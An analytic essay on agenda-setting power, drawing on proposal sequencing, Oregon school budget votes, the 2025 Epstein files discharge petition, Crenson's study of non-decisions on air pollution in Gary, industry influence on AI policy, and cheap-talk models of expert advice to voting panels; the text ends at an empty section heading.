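Suppose a non-voting chair wants all of a $100,000 fund to go to head office. Three members each want as much as possible for their own branch. The chair may make three proposals, and whatever passes becomes the fallback for the next vote. Members vote yes only if they expect to end up with more.

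| | First member | Second member | Third member | Head office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $32,000 | $33,000 | $35,000 | $0 |
| Proposal 1 | $33,000 | $34,000 | $0 | $33,000 |
| Proposal 2 | $34,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $65,000 |
| Proposal 3 | $0 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $97,000 |

Members who don't look ahead will pass all three proposals, since each gives two of them at least $1,000 extra. Members who do look ahead will pass them too, which is harder to believe because it means the third member votes for a first proposal that takes away $35,000.

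The second and third members vote yes every time because refusing proposal 1 at the start would leave each of them $1,000 worse off. If the starting point survived until the last vote, the chair would offer proposal 1, the first and second members would accept it, and the third would get nothing. But the chair would already have offered proposal 1 in the second round. If it passed then, it would become the fallback, and the chair could win the last vote with proposal 2, which gives the third member $1,000 instead of nothing and the first member $34,000 instead of $33,000. The first and third members would foresee this and vote for proposal 1 in the second round. Refusing it at the start would therefore only change the final result from proposal 3 to proposal 2. The second and third members would do far better by refusing everything together, but neither can trust the other to hold out until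 the last vote.

In the first section, the chair had to know whether members would look ahead. This chair can make the same three proposals either way.

The chair's success depends on several conditions. The chair alone must control all the proposals and be free to adapt them after each vote. There must be a final round, and enough rounds before it. For a finite list of options, one round fewer than the number of options is always enough, and three are enough when a group divides money by simple majority. Voters must be unable to commit to refusing together. Finally, the choice must be "manipulable", meaning that unless the current option is already the chair's favourite, there is always some change that the chair and a majority both want.

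A single budget figure fails this last test. If the voters' ideal budget is 100 and the fallback is 40, the district can get 160, but no majority will then approve more. Voters who refuse 160 in an early round will face it again in the last, so extra rounds don't get the district more than it could get from one vote.

Manipulability is almost unavoidable when policies vary along three or more dimensions, under the standard assumption that people judge a policy by its distance from their ideal. This is true even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter wants something very different. So a setter facing a decision with one or two dimensions can gain by adding another issue, even one that is already settled. Ali and colleagues' theorem assumes that people know one another's preferences and reason perfectly, and the Oregon elections do not test it.

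### Repeated votes, rivals and informed voters

Voters can reject a budget and wait for a better offer, and Oregon's often did. They approved only 15 of 105 school levies in May 1984, and a state official told Education Week (*Grades Are Skewed*, 1984) that residents tended to refuse the first time, forcing districts to trim their budgets and ask again. Among 111 districts that held votes in 1971, Ladha and colleagues found that 69 passed a budget on the first attempt, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and four on the fourth.

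Repeated votes restrain a proposer who has asked for too much, but they also let a district propose a high budget first, hope that its supporters turn out, and lower the budget only if they don't. Ladha and colleagues found no sign that districts learned about their voters from a defeat. Waiting helps voters less as the school year approaches, because the fallback stays the same however many proposals they have refused.

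A rival proposer is a stronger check. If someone else could put a budget of 100 on the ballot against the district's 200, the 100 would win. Romer and Rosenthal recognised that groups wanting lower spending had a strong incentive to break the district's monopoly on proposals, but thought that organising them could be very costly. A board can allow rival proposals more easily, by letting any member move an amendment.

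Informing voters can correct a mistaken view of the fallback. Ladha and colleagues estimated that Oregon voters overlooked much of the state aid their districts received, which made the fallback look worse than it was and allowed districts to win larger budgets. Lupia (1992) showed that, under some conditions, any uncertainty among voters lets a monopoly proposer limit them to a choice between the status quo and the proposer's favourite policy. But the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model are fully informed and still approve 200, because the fallback really is bad.

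In Grosz and Milton's model, uncertainty about how residents will vote limits how much a district can exploit its control over the proposal, because asking for too much risks getting nothing. A board loses that protection if it tells managers in advance the worst terms it would accept.

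## The Epstein files petition: keeping a popular bill from a vote

An Oregon school district chose the one budget that voters could accept or reject. Legislative leaders can prevent a vote altogether, which political scientists call gatekeeping or negative agenda control. The status quo then stays in force, and nobody has to defend it against an alternative.

In 2025 the leaders of the US House of Representatives held back a bill that would make the Justice Department publish its unclassified records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in federal custody in 2019. The *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2025) would give the department 30 days to do so. Supporters began trying to force a vote in July. They got one on 18 November, and the bill passed by 427 votes to 1.

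### How members can force a vote

The Speaker, other majority-party leaders and the committees decide which bills reach the House floor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026), a discharge petition is generally the only way to get a bill to the floor without help from any of them. It needs 218 members' signatures, a majority of the full House.

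Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, used the form of petition that has become common in recent Congresses. He wrote a special rule, a resolution setting the terms for debating a bill in the House, and petitioned to take it away from the Rules Committee. The bill must first spend 30 legislative days in committee, and the special rule seven. A legislative day is normally a day on which the House meets, so recesses lengthen these waits. Once 218 members have signed, nobody can withdraw their signature, and another seven legislative days must pass before a signer can give notice of the motion to discharge. The Speaker must then schedule the motion within two legislative days.

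Massie submitted the special rule on 15 July and filed the petition on 2 September, according to the Clerk of the House. Roll Call's *Epstein discharge petition picks up decisive signature in the House* (2025) reported that the petition was stuck at 217 signatures until Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat, signed it on 12 November. That was 71 days after the filing and 50 days after Grijalva won a special election. She was sworn in only on the day she signed, and Democrats accused the Speaker, Mike Johnson, of delaying her swearing-in to put off the vote.

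The leadership brought up the bill on 18 November without waiting for Massie's motion to discharge, so the House never voted on that motion. It used suspension of the rules, a shortcut that requires a two-thirds majority. The Congressional Record (2025) lists 427 votes in favour, one against and five members not voting. The Senate passed the bill unchanged the next day, and the president signed it.

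### The Speaker's reasons

Johnson voted for the bill while calling it flawed, and entered six objections in the Congressional Record. He argued that it didn't protect victims' privacy well enough, could expose innocent people by releasing allegations that investigators had found to be false, and might breach grand jury secrecy. He also said that its exception for images of child sexual abuse relied on a definition that the cited statute doesn't contain, and he feared that the bill would expose informants and rush the release of classified material. He complained that the sponsors would not agree to amendments. Jamie Raskin, who led the debate for the Democrats, replied that the bill already allowed the department to remove victims' names.

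These are reasons to amend the bill, and the leadership had months to offer its own version. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Rules Committee can respond to a petition by bringing forward its own terms for the bill, or an alternative to it. Johnson also said that the House Oversight Committee was already releasing Epstein documents, including flight logs and financial records from the estate that the bill did not cover. This argument better explains why there was no vote, because it implied that the bill was unnecessary. Massie disagreed and said that Johnson was trying to stop the release, according to the Denver Gazette (2025).

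### Four signatures, 216 votes

Only four Republicans signed the petition, but 216 voted for the bill, according to JURIST's *US lawmakers vote to release Epstein files* (2025). Part of the gap came from President Trump's change of position. He had said he would regard support for the effort as a "hostile act", and endorsed it only two days before the vote, according to Axios's *House votes to release the Epstein files* (2025). So the bill had less support in the summer than the 427 votes for it suggest.

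Trump's reversal can't explain all of it, though. While he still opposed the bill, Republican leaders expected nearly half of their members to vote for it if it reached the floor, according to The Daily Signal's *How Democrats Are Planning to Force House Republicans to Take Tough Votes*. With the Democrats, they would have made a comfortable majority. So roughly a hundred Republicans were apparently willing to vote for the bill but not to sign the petition.

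Signing the petition was riskier for a Republican than not signing, because it meant defying the party's leaders and the president. Members who didn't sign could avoid that conflict, and could also avoid one with voters as long as the bill never came to a vote. As the petition neared 218 signatures, White House officials pressed the Republican signers to withdraw, the Washington Examiner reported in *Every House Republican, bar one, votes to release Epstein files*.

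Opponents of the petition knew whom to press because signatures on discharge petitions are public. In 1993 Representative James Inhofe proposed publishing the signers' names, but the Rules Committee kept his proposal from a vote. Inhofe petitioned to discharge it and threatened to name everyone who refused to sign. The petition reached 218 signatures, and the House then adopted the change by 384 votes to 40, according to Leader's Edge (2026). The change was meant to show voters who had signed, but Leader's Edge points out that it also lets leaders watch signatures arrive and press members to hold back.

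The four Republican signers did not challenge their leaders' control of the floor more generally. Directly after the Epstein vote, the House voted 217 to 211 to end debate on the leadership's agenda for a series of other bills, and all four voted with the leadership.

### Which policies a party will protect

Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay's *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees* (1983) analysed a committee that anticipates what the full chamber will do with its bill. Cox and McCubbins's *Setting the Agenda* (2005) applied similar reasoning to the majority party in the US House.

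Suppose every policy on some subject lies on a scale from 0 to 100, and members prefer policies closer to their own ideal. The median member of the House wants 50, and the majority party's median member wants 70. If members can amend freely, any bill that reaches the floor ends up at 50, because 50 beats every other policy in a head-to-head majority vote.

The party therefore has to compare the present policy with 50, which is 20 points from what its median member wants. It will keep any policy between 50 and 90, since these are less than 20 points from 70, even if it dislikes the policy. If the present policy is 80, both the House and the party would like a lower number, but opening the subject would move the policy to 50, so the party prefers to leave it at 80.

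The result is different if the party can also forbid amendments. It then has a proposal monopoly like the Oregon school district's.

| Present policy | Result if members can amend freely | Result if the party can forbid amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | No vote, stays at 60 | No vote, stays at 60 |
| 80 | No vote, stays at 80 | 70 |
| 95 | 50 | 70 |

If current policy is at 80, the party can now offer 70, and the House's median member will accept it as an improvement. The party still needs to block votes only on policies between 50 and 70. A party that controls amendments therefore blocks fewer subjects but gets more of what it wants from the votes it allows.

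House leaders often forbid amendments. House Rules Committee Democrats (2025) counted 95 measures that came to the floor in 2025 under closed rules, which allow no amendments, and put the share at more than four in five. They were attacking Johnson's leadership, but anyone can check their count against the public resolutions.

The leaders have less control over amendments when they are short of votes. Jenkins, Monroe and Provins (2023), in *The best system is to have one party govern*, looked at bills on which the majority's leaders had to canvass their own members for support. They reasoned that the minority could then demand concessions by threatening to withhold votes. On these bills, the minority supported more amendments that failed, and more amendments passed against the majority party's wishes. Even the failed amendments may reflect minority influence, because they had to reach the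 floor before they could fail there. The study compares different bills, so some of the pattern may exist because contentious bills attract both canvassing and amendments.

### How often each party loses

Political scientists say that a party is "rolled" when a bill passes even though most of the party's members vote against it. In the model, the minority can be rolled but a gatekeeping majority can't, because the majority allows a vote only when its median member prefers 50 to the present policy.

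The record of House votes largely fits this pattern. In Cox and McCubbins's counts, the majority party typically lost only a few per cent of votes on final passage, while the minority lost many times as often. They date the majority's control of the agenda to rules that the House adopted in 1890. In *Agenda Control and Electoral Success in the U.S. House*, Fortunato and Monroe found that majority successes were so dominant in every session that, they concede, many readers might dismiss the remaining results as noise.

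Keith Krehbiel, a political scientist, has long argued that members' own preferences could produce such patterns without party leaders' involvement. Because the majority party has more members, the median House member usually belongs to it and may well agree with most of the party. To see how much this could matter, suppose that current policies are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that every bill that reaches the floor ends at 50.

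| Majority and minority medians | Does the majority keep bills from a vote? | Votes the majority loses | Votes the minority loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30 | No | 40% | 40% |
| 70 and 30 | Yes | 0% | 67% |
| 55 and 20 | No | 10% | 50% |

In the last row nobody controls the agenda, but the minority still loses five times as often as the majority. A lopsided record of losses is therefore weak evidence of gatekeeping unless we also know what members want. Their preferences are hard to determine because the usual evidence is how they voted on the questions that leaders allowed to come to a vote.

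Loss rates can also miss gatekeeping. Most Republicans voted for the Epstein bill, so anyone counting losses would record it as a success for the majority party, even though its leaders had spent months trying to prevent the vote. In the simple model, members who prefer current policy vote against changing it. But members also care how a vote will look, and may publicly support a bill they were content not to vote on.

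The petition itself is better evidence against Krehbiel, because if preferences alone decided what the House did, a bill with majority support would have reached the floor quickly. But the majority did eventually get its way, and one prominent case can't show how many lesser-known bills leaders hold back.

### What donors pay for

Campaign donations provide another way to separate the effect of a legislator's post from that of his or her opinions. *Research shows how industry spends to influence the legislative agenda* (Mordfin, 2017) describes a study by Alexander Fouirnaies that compared donations to legislators in all 99 US state chambers before and after they became committee chairs or party leaders. Industries gave more to new chairs, but mainly to those whose committees regulated them. Energy firms, for instance, responded to who chaired the energy committee and took little interest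 in other chairs. When states removed limits on donations, chairs and party leaders gained disproportionately.

A legislator who becomes a chair usually keeps the same beliefs and still has only one vote. The extra money suggests that donors expect something else from chairs, and Fouirnaies thinks it is influence over which bills come up. He calls this evidence indirect. A chair can bring up a bill that a firm wants or hold back one it opposes, and the donations don't show which of these the firms were paying for.

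### How strong the gate is

Christophe Crombez, Tim Groseclose and Krehbiel pointed out in *Gatekeeping* (2006) that committees seldom have a formal right to keep a bill from the floor for good. Most legislatures give a determined majority some way to take the bill back. In the House, for example, leaders could not lawfully stop 218 members who were willing to sign the petition and wait, so their power came from making the process slow and unpleasant.

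House members filed 563 discharge petitions from 1931 to the early 2000s, and only 47 obtained the required signatures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Discharge Rule in the House* (2003). Many of the other 516 proposals probably lacked majority support, so the low number doesn't show that leaders blocked them against a majority's wishes. Petitions can also work as threats. Don Wolfensberger, in a column excerpted by Claremont McKenna College, counts 26 that the House adopted in the same period and another 42 that it considered by other means.

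Since 2024, petitions have succeeded much more often, partly because the Republican majority has been very narrow. Bloomberg Government's *Forced House Votes Take Off as Rank-and-File Flex Their Power* (2025) gave the party balance in November 2025 as 219 to 214, so four Republicans could complete a petition that every Democrat had signed. In a House divided 240 to 195, it would take 23 members of the majority.

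Two petitions reached 218 signatures in 2024, and four did in 2025. By late May 2026, eight had done so in the 2025–26 Congress, a record, according to Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026). The eighth, for a bill to speed up negotiations over union contracts, took exactly a month to reach 218. Massie filed the Congress's twenty-seventh petition on 31 August, according to the Clerk of the House's *Discharge Petition No. 27* (2026).

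Forcing a vote has not usually changed the law. Both of the 2024 petitions led to new laws, but of the eight petitions that Axios counted in May 2026, only the Epstein petition had done so. Several other bills had passed the House and then stalled in the Senate, where a House discharge petition has no force.

Leaders can also win after a petition succeeds. In 2025 Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, gathered 218 signatures for a proposal to let new parents vote by proxy. The House then adopted a resolution that set her proposal aside and instead let an absent member pair with one on the other side. The leadership could also change the rules. Axios reported that Johnson had briefly floated making petitions harder, though he told Fox News Digital that he had been misquoted, according to The Washington Times (2025). Steve Scalise, the majority leader, said he would like a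 higher threshold for many such motions.

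## Air pollution in Gary, Indiana: questions that are never put

Unlike the Epstein bill, which House leaders worked to keep from a vote, air pollution in the steel city of Gary, Indiana, was for years not an issue before the city government at all. Neighboring East Chicago, which had a similar population and equally dirty air, passed a law to control air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

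The political scientist Matthew Crenson tried to explain those thirteen years in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Steven Lukes's *Power* (2021, first published in 1974) presents Crenson's work as a good example of how to study something that did not happen. Crenson began by showing that neither pollution levels nor the make-up of the population could fully explain why some American cities dealt with dirty air later than others. Gary and East Chicago were alike in both respects but differed in others.

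| | East Chicago | Gary |
|---|---|---|
| Year it acted on air pollution | 1949 | 1962 |
| Steel companies | Several | U.S. Steel dominated the town |
| Party organisation | No strong one when the law passed | Strong |

### How a company can keep a subject quiet

U.S. Steel had built Gary, and the city owed its prosperity to the company. Crenson argued that the company's reputation was enough to keep air pollution from becoming an issue for a long time, because people expected it to object and so did not raise the subject. When activists did raise it, they could not get U.S. Steel to take a side. Its executives agreed that pollution was terrible and then did nothing. One activist recalled, "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!"

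Air pollution eventually became a public issue, largely because the state or federal government threatened to step in. Even then, according to Crenson, U.S. Steel influenced the law's contents, though it seldom intervened in the discussions.

An example with invented numbers shows how a reputation could do this. Suppose a councillor thinks that clean air would bring the city 10 points of benefit and that losing its only steel company would do 100 points of harm. The councillor will keep quiet if the chance of driving the company away seems higher than one in ten. If four equal companies share the industry and only one is likely to leave, the loss is 25 points, and the councillor will keep quiet only if the chance seems higher than four in ten. The company doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the councillor acts on a guess and, by keeping quiet, never finds out whether it was right.

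Such fears were reasonable in this part of Indiana. In 1969 Carl Weigand, a local air pollution official, complained that pollution rules sometimes went unenforced after a company merely phoned a councilman or city hall and mentioned moving an operation. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) quotes his remark, which concerned a smelter elsewhere in the region. The remark supports Crenson's explanation but also casts some doubt on it, because phone calls leave little record and some of what looked like inaction in Gary may have been lobbying.

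### What the survey of 51 cities added

Gary had both a strong party organisation and a dominant company, and two cities are too few to separate the effects of each. Crenson therefore compared interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution was less likely to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry stayed silent about it.

Strong parties usually held the issue back too. Crenson reasoned that American party machines handed out benefits to particular people, whereas clean air benefits everyone a little and puts the cost on a few companies. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because the party wanted influence with industry and could use the issue to bargain for it. If this is right, Gary's party organisation is unlikely to explain its delay, which makes U.S. Steel a more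 likely cause.

Crenson also found that cities preoccupied with business development tended to ignore dirty air. An agenda setter could use this pattern to keep a subject off the agenda without mentioning it, by promoting another subject instead.

Leaders in the survey may have judged industry's power partly by how rarely anyone challenged it. If so, leaders in cities where nobody raised pollution would tend to report powerful industries, whatever the real reason nobody did. This is less of a problem for the comparison of Gary and East Chicago, because U.S. Steel's dominance of Gary was clear from the number of employers.

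### Non-decisions and the shaping of wants

Crenson was applying an idea from Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, political scientists who were dissatisfied with how their colleagues studied power. The leading example of their colleagues' approach was Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl examined decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations, and found that different people had power over each. He concluded that almost any dissatisfied group could find someone in politics to speak for it. Lukes objected that Dahl had examined only groups that got a hearing.

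Bachrach and Baratz proposed in 1962 that people also have power to the extent that they create or reinforce, consciously or not, "barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts" (quoted in Understanding Society, *Lukes on power*, 2010). Their *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) described how a community's values, rules and power relations can stop a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. The result is a non-decision, which differs from a council's vote to postpone a clean-air law because the council never has to consider the law at all.

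Their example was a small town known by the pseudonym Springdale, where the school administrators had serious complaints. The town's leaders were mostly not professionals, rural values prevailed, and by tradition the town settled every issue by unanimous vote. The administrators expected to lose, so they kept their complaints to themselves and made no proposals for anyone to reject.

Lukes thought this account did not go far enough. The Springdale administrators at least knew what they wanted. Lukes argued that the most effective use of power is to shape people's wants so that they have no complaints, for instance through control of information, upbringing or the mass media. People may accept their position because they cannot imagine another, or because they think it natural or even divinely ordained. He called this shaping of wants the third dimension of power. The first two are winning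 open disputes and keeping grievances out of politics.

John Gaventa used these ideas to study why people in an Appalachian valley so often stayed quiet about inequality. According to Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of study notes on his book, he drew on earlier cases, including Crenson's, and linked people's absence from politics more to fear, vulnerability and an agenda that was already set than to apathy. But fear is a reason for hiding a grievance, so it fits Bachrach and Baratz's account at least as well as Lukes's.

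The same is true of much of the evidence from Gary. The city had activists who wanted cleaner air, and its residents lived for thirteen years beside a city with a pollution law, so they could almost certainly imagine having one. Lukes placed Crenson's study on the border between the two accounts, citing Crenson's argument that local institutions can influence what people choose to care about and can keep a minority opinion from becoming a majority one. That is plausible, but Gary is much better evidence that people kept quiet about something they wanted than that U.S. Steel changed what they wanted.

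### Can anyone observe a question that nobody asked?

Nelson Polsby, who defended Dahl's approach, pointed out that for everything that happens, an infinite number of other things do not, so a researcher has to pick out the ones that matter. Polsby was willing to count outcomes that many residents wanted and failed to get, but thought that researchers would usually find these through the ordinary study of decisions if people pursued them openly. He considered it illegitimate for outsiders to choose outcomes that the residents did not care about.

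Raymond Wolfinger added that if people don't protest when a theory of their interests predicts they will, either someone's power stopped them or the theory was wrong about their interests. He saw no way to tell which.

Bachrach and Baratz accepted that a non-decision is invisible, but replied that researchers can observe the underlying grievance and the rules and values that obstruct it. They later said that where there is no conflict, open or hidden, one must presume that people agree with the way things are. Lukes rejected this presumption because it rules out manufactured agreement by definition. He proposed that researchers should have to show what people would have done without the alleged power and how that power stopped them.

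Comparing Gary with East Chicago helps with the first of these. Crenson didn't have to choose from everything Gary had failed to do, because a similar city next door had acted on air pollution. The comparison also helps with Wolfinger's problem, because if people in steel towns didn't mind the smoke, East Chicago should have ignored it too.

It is harder to show that Gary residents' silence went against their interests. Lukes thought it obvious that people would rather not be poisoned, provided that clean air did not mean higher unemployment. Residents who believed it would mean fewer jobs might have preferred dirty air and a job. Their silence would then have been a choice, even if U.S. Steel's position made speaking up look much worse than it did in East Chicago.

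Lukes responded to the charge that analysts invent other people's "real" interests by arguing that people must identify these interests themselves, through what they choose when the power in question no longer affects them. This principle is reasonable but hard to apply in advance, because until people can make that choice, an analyst still has to predict it.

Lukes therefore suggested watching what people do in "abnormal times", when control weakens. His examples included Czechoslovakia in 1968 and, from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, the Church's loss of followers when the French Revolution cut it off from them. He also looked at how people use smaller opportunities in normal times. Lower castes in India often adopted Brahmin customs to raise their standing, although the caste system forbade this in theory. Many Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which offered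 hope of escaping caste discrimination.

These cases are good evidence that people had not fully accepted their position, which makes it awkward to use them as evidence that their wants had been shaped. People who leave as soon as they see a way out may have wanted to leave all along and kept quiet because they had no chance of succeeding. They may also have started wanting to leave only when circumstances changed. Lukes himself said that such evidence could never be conclusive.

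Non-decisions are easier to observe when they fail. Bachrach and Baratz expected that once a suppressed issue got through, its opponents would act openly and deliberately. Thomas Shriver, Alison Adams and Chris Messer found this in their research on industrial pollution, described in Discard Studies' *New Article Alert! Power, Quiescence, and Pollution* (2014). When elites could not prevent a collective challenge, they sometimes vilified, isolated, threatened or economically punished activists. These reactions suggest what residents may have feared before anyone spoke up.

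*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) raised a different objection, that the term mixes covert control by particular people with the general bias of a community's institutions. These problems need different remedies. An investigator can look for a person who secretly keeps items off an agenda, but if a unanimity rule discourages people from raising them, the remedy is to change the rule.

### Influence without a message

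Even Bachrach and Baratz's definition of manipulation does not fit Gary. They said that a manipulator makes a demand but disguises its nature and source, so that the other person doesn't notice it. On Crenson's account, U.S. Steel often made no demand. Bachrach and Baratz's definition of power doesn't fit well either, because it requires a threat and clear communication of what the other person must do.

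A company can also exercise power without intending to. Lukes accepted that it might not even realise it was doing so, provided that it could have found out what effect it was having. A drug company that fails to check whether its product is dangerous meets this condition, but cigarette companies did not before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. Activists were telling U.S. Steel's executives about the problem, so the executives at least had reason to ask what effect their silence was having.

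The influence also does not need a particular target. A councillor, a party official and a newspaper editor could each decide separately that the subject was not worth the trouble. Similarly, a board's secretary might leave a safety question off the agenda because they know the chief executive dislikes it. Nobody has sent a message that could be checked for deception, and the chief executive may not know that the secretary ever considered the question.

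### What experts say about influence over AI policy

The closest study of AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It is based on 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, academia and civil society, mostly in the United States. The researchers showed the experts a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

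| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
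| Private threats | 0 |

Experts described companies holding workshops for policymakers on which harms from AI deserved attention. One said the focus on generating text and images distracted from police, military and surveillance uses. Others worried that companies' voluntary safety commitments were setting the agenda for regulation, or that companies chose convenient measures of harm, such as the demographic diversity of generated images. Some companies preferred to argue about technical details, which they knew better than anyone else and which many civil society groups could not easily debate.

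The count for agenda-setting is high partly because Wei and colleagues defined it broadly, to include setting priorities, emphasising some perspectives or data over others, and framing problems in ways that suit industry. The counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models at the time, and most did not think that industry had already captured US policy, that is, turned it against the public interest.

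In most of the examples, companies said or published something, which U.S. Steel largely avoided doing. A closer parallel is the 2023 announcement by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that it would fund political candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert reported that many elected officials took this to mean the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. A politician who dropped the subject after reading the announcement would have reacted much as Gary's councillors may have.

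The study could easily have missed this kind of reaction. Its examples of private threats include a regulator who declines to investigate a company because it might sue, which is very close to what Crenson described. No expert named private threats as a current channel, but the experts were asked what companies were doing, and in such a case the company may have done nothing. Interviews are also poorly suited to finding subjects that nobody thought to raise. Crenson could compare Gary with East Chicago, but Wei and colleagues had no similar place where the AI industry was weaker.

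The AI Accountability Lab's later paper *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* classifies the most common methods industry uses to influence AI regulation. It also draws lessons from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, including binding rules for contacts between government and companies. Such rules can expose private meetings or phone calls like the ones Weigand complained about, but they would have revealed much less about a company that could influence officials without contacting them.

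## A biased expert before a three-member panel: what advice can do when it cannot be checked

Unlike U.S. Steel, which influenced Gary largely by staying silent, expert advisers influence a group by what they tell it, and the members often can't check it. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for advice that is free to give and that listeners cannot verify. A rational person who decides alone never loses, on average, by listening to such advice, because he or she can ignore it, but a group that votes can lose by listening even when the adviser tells the truth.

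### What one listener can believe

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a well-informed adviser and a decision-maker want somewhat different things. Suppose a manager must decide how much to spend on repairing a bridge. The right amount is equally likely to be any figure from zero to $1 million, and only the engineer knows it. The engineer always wants to spend $100,000 more than the right amount. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between the amount spent and the amount that person wants, so missing by $200,000 is four times as bad as missing by $100,000.

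If the manager believed exact figures, the engineer would add $100,000 to each. A manager who expected this would subtract $100,000, and the engineer would then add more. So the manager cannot believe exact figures, but can believe a rougher statement, such as one that the right amount is above or below some cut-off.

To find the cut-off, measure money in millions and call the cut-off *c* and the engineer's bias *b*. A manager who hears "below *c*" spends the middle of that range, *c*/2. One who hears "above *c*" spends (1 + *c*)/2. If the right amount is exactly *c*, the engineer must be indifferent between the two statements, because otherwise an engineer whose figure was just to one side of *c* would gain by lying. That engineer's ideal amount, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two possible budgets:

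*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = 1/4 + *c*/2

This gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*. With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, or $300,000, and the manager spends either $150,000 or $650,000. If the right amount is $200,000, the engineer would like $300,000 but tells the truth, because the only possible exaggeration would lead the manager to spend $650,000, which is much further from $300,000 than $150,000 is.

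The same reasoning rules out advice with more than two ranges. To be credible, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the engineer's bias, which is $400,000 here. Two ranges of $300,000 and $700,000 fit into $1 million, but three cannot, because even if the lowest had no width, the others would need $400,000 and $800,000. An engineer with a bias of only $10,000 could credibly distinguish seven ranges. Sobel and Crawford's general result is that advice of this kind always takes the form of ranges, and can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer. Their original proof contained errors, but the theorem was right, and Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected the proof.

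Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course on game theory, covers several ways to do better than a single statement. Applied to the bridge, they give these results:

| Arrangement | Manager's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| No advice | $289,000 |
| One statement, above or below $300,000 | $176,000 |
| Two rounds of talk with a lottery between them | $173,000 |
| The engineer chooses the budget, up to $900,000 | $93,000 |

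The manager does best by letting the engineer set the budget up to a cap, even though the engineer then overspends by $100,000 most of the time. This works only if the manager can promise not to interfere. Otherwise the manager would work out the right amount from the engineer's choice and cut the budget, and the engineer would go back to exaggerating.

### Three members and a rotating loser

In a hypothetical case, an expert advises a panel of three, Reyes, Sato and Tembo, who decide by majority vote whether to approve a project. The project will benefit two of them and badly hurt the third. Each is equally likely to be the loser, and only the expert knows who it is. Rejecting the project gives everyone zero.

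| Loser | Reyes | Sato | Tembo | Who approves if the expert names the loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes | −3 | +1 | +1 | Sato and Tembo |
| Sato | +1 | −3 | +1 | Reyes and Tembo |
| Tembo | +1 | +1 | −3 | Reyes and Sato |
| Average | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | |

Without advice, each member expects to lose a third of a point if the project passes, so all three reject it. If the expert names the member who would lose, the other two vote yes. The project then always passes, and before the meeting each member can expect to be a third of a point worse off than without the expert.

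The members can believe what the expert says about who would lose from the project, even though the expert wants approval whatever the facts are. The expert wins the panel's approval whichever member he or she names as the loser, and so has no reason to lie. If Reyes alone made the decision, the expert would never admit that Reyes was the loser, so Reyes would learn nothing from the advice and would reject the project.

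In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved more generally that an expert who always wants the same thing can still make credible comparisons if the information has at least two dimensions and listeners know what the expert wants. In one of their examples, a seller has two products and a customer may buy one or neither. Without advice, the customer buys half the time. If the seller says which product is better, the chance of a sale rises to two-thirds, and the customer also benefits from a better-informed choice. The panel's members lose because each is also bound by how the other two use the information.

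The members could avoid the loss by agreeing in advance not to hear the expert. An agreement to listen and then vote no would be much weaker, because two members would gain by breaking it once the expert had spoken. Looking ahead sometimes protected voters from an agenda setter, but it does not help here because there is only one vote and both members of the majority are right about their own interests.

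### Why cycles and harmful advice go together

Schnakenberg (2015), in *Expert advice to a voting body*, proved that any voting rule that allows cycles in a group's preferences, such as majority cycles, also allows an expert to persuade voters in a way that leaves every voter worse off on average. The theorem covers many voters, policies with several dimensions and a broad class of voting rules.

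The panel shows why agenda-setting and control of information are connected. Any two of the three members can approve the project, and no member belongs to all three possible pairs. The cycle in the grant committee depended on the same fact, since a different pair of members carried each vote.

Suppose instead that nothing could pass without Reyes's vote. The group's preferences could not run in a circle, because Reyes's own preferences would have to do the same. An expert seeking approval also could not harm Reyes on average, because Reyes would vote yes only after hearing something that made the project worth having.

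The theorem shows that harmful advice is possible under these rules, but not how often members' interests divide in the required way. An expert whose project always hurt the same member would be helping the other two. Schnakenberg's 2014 dissertation, *Communication in Collective Choice Environments*, describes the harmful expert as strategically obscuring information to appeal to different coalitions at different times. *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting* (Schnakenberg 2017) applies the idea to interest groups, which can write different messages for different winning coalitions of legislators.

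Whether members hear advice together or separately also matters. Wolitzky notes that an adviser may be more truthful in public if one listener wants less exaggeration and another wants more, because the two temptations can cancel out. But if one listener shares the adviser's aims and another strongly opposes them, the adviser may speak frankly to the first only in private.

### Choosing whom to inform first

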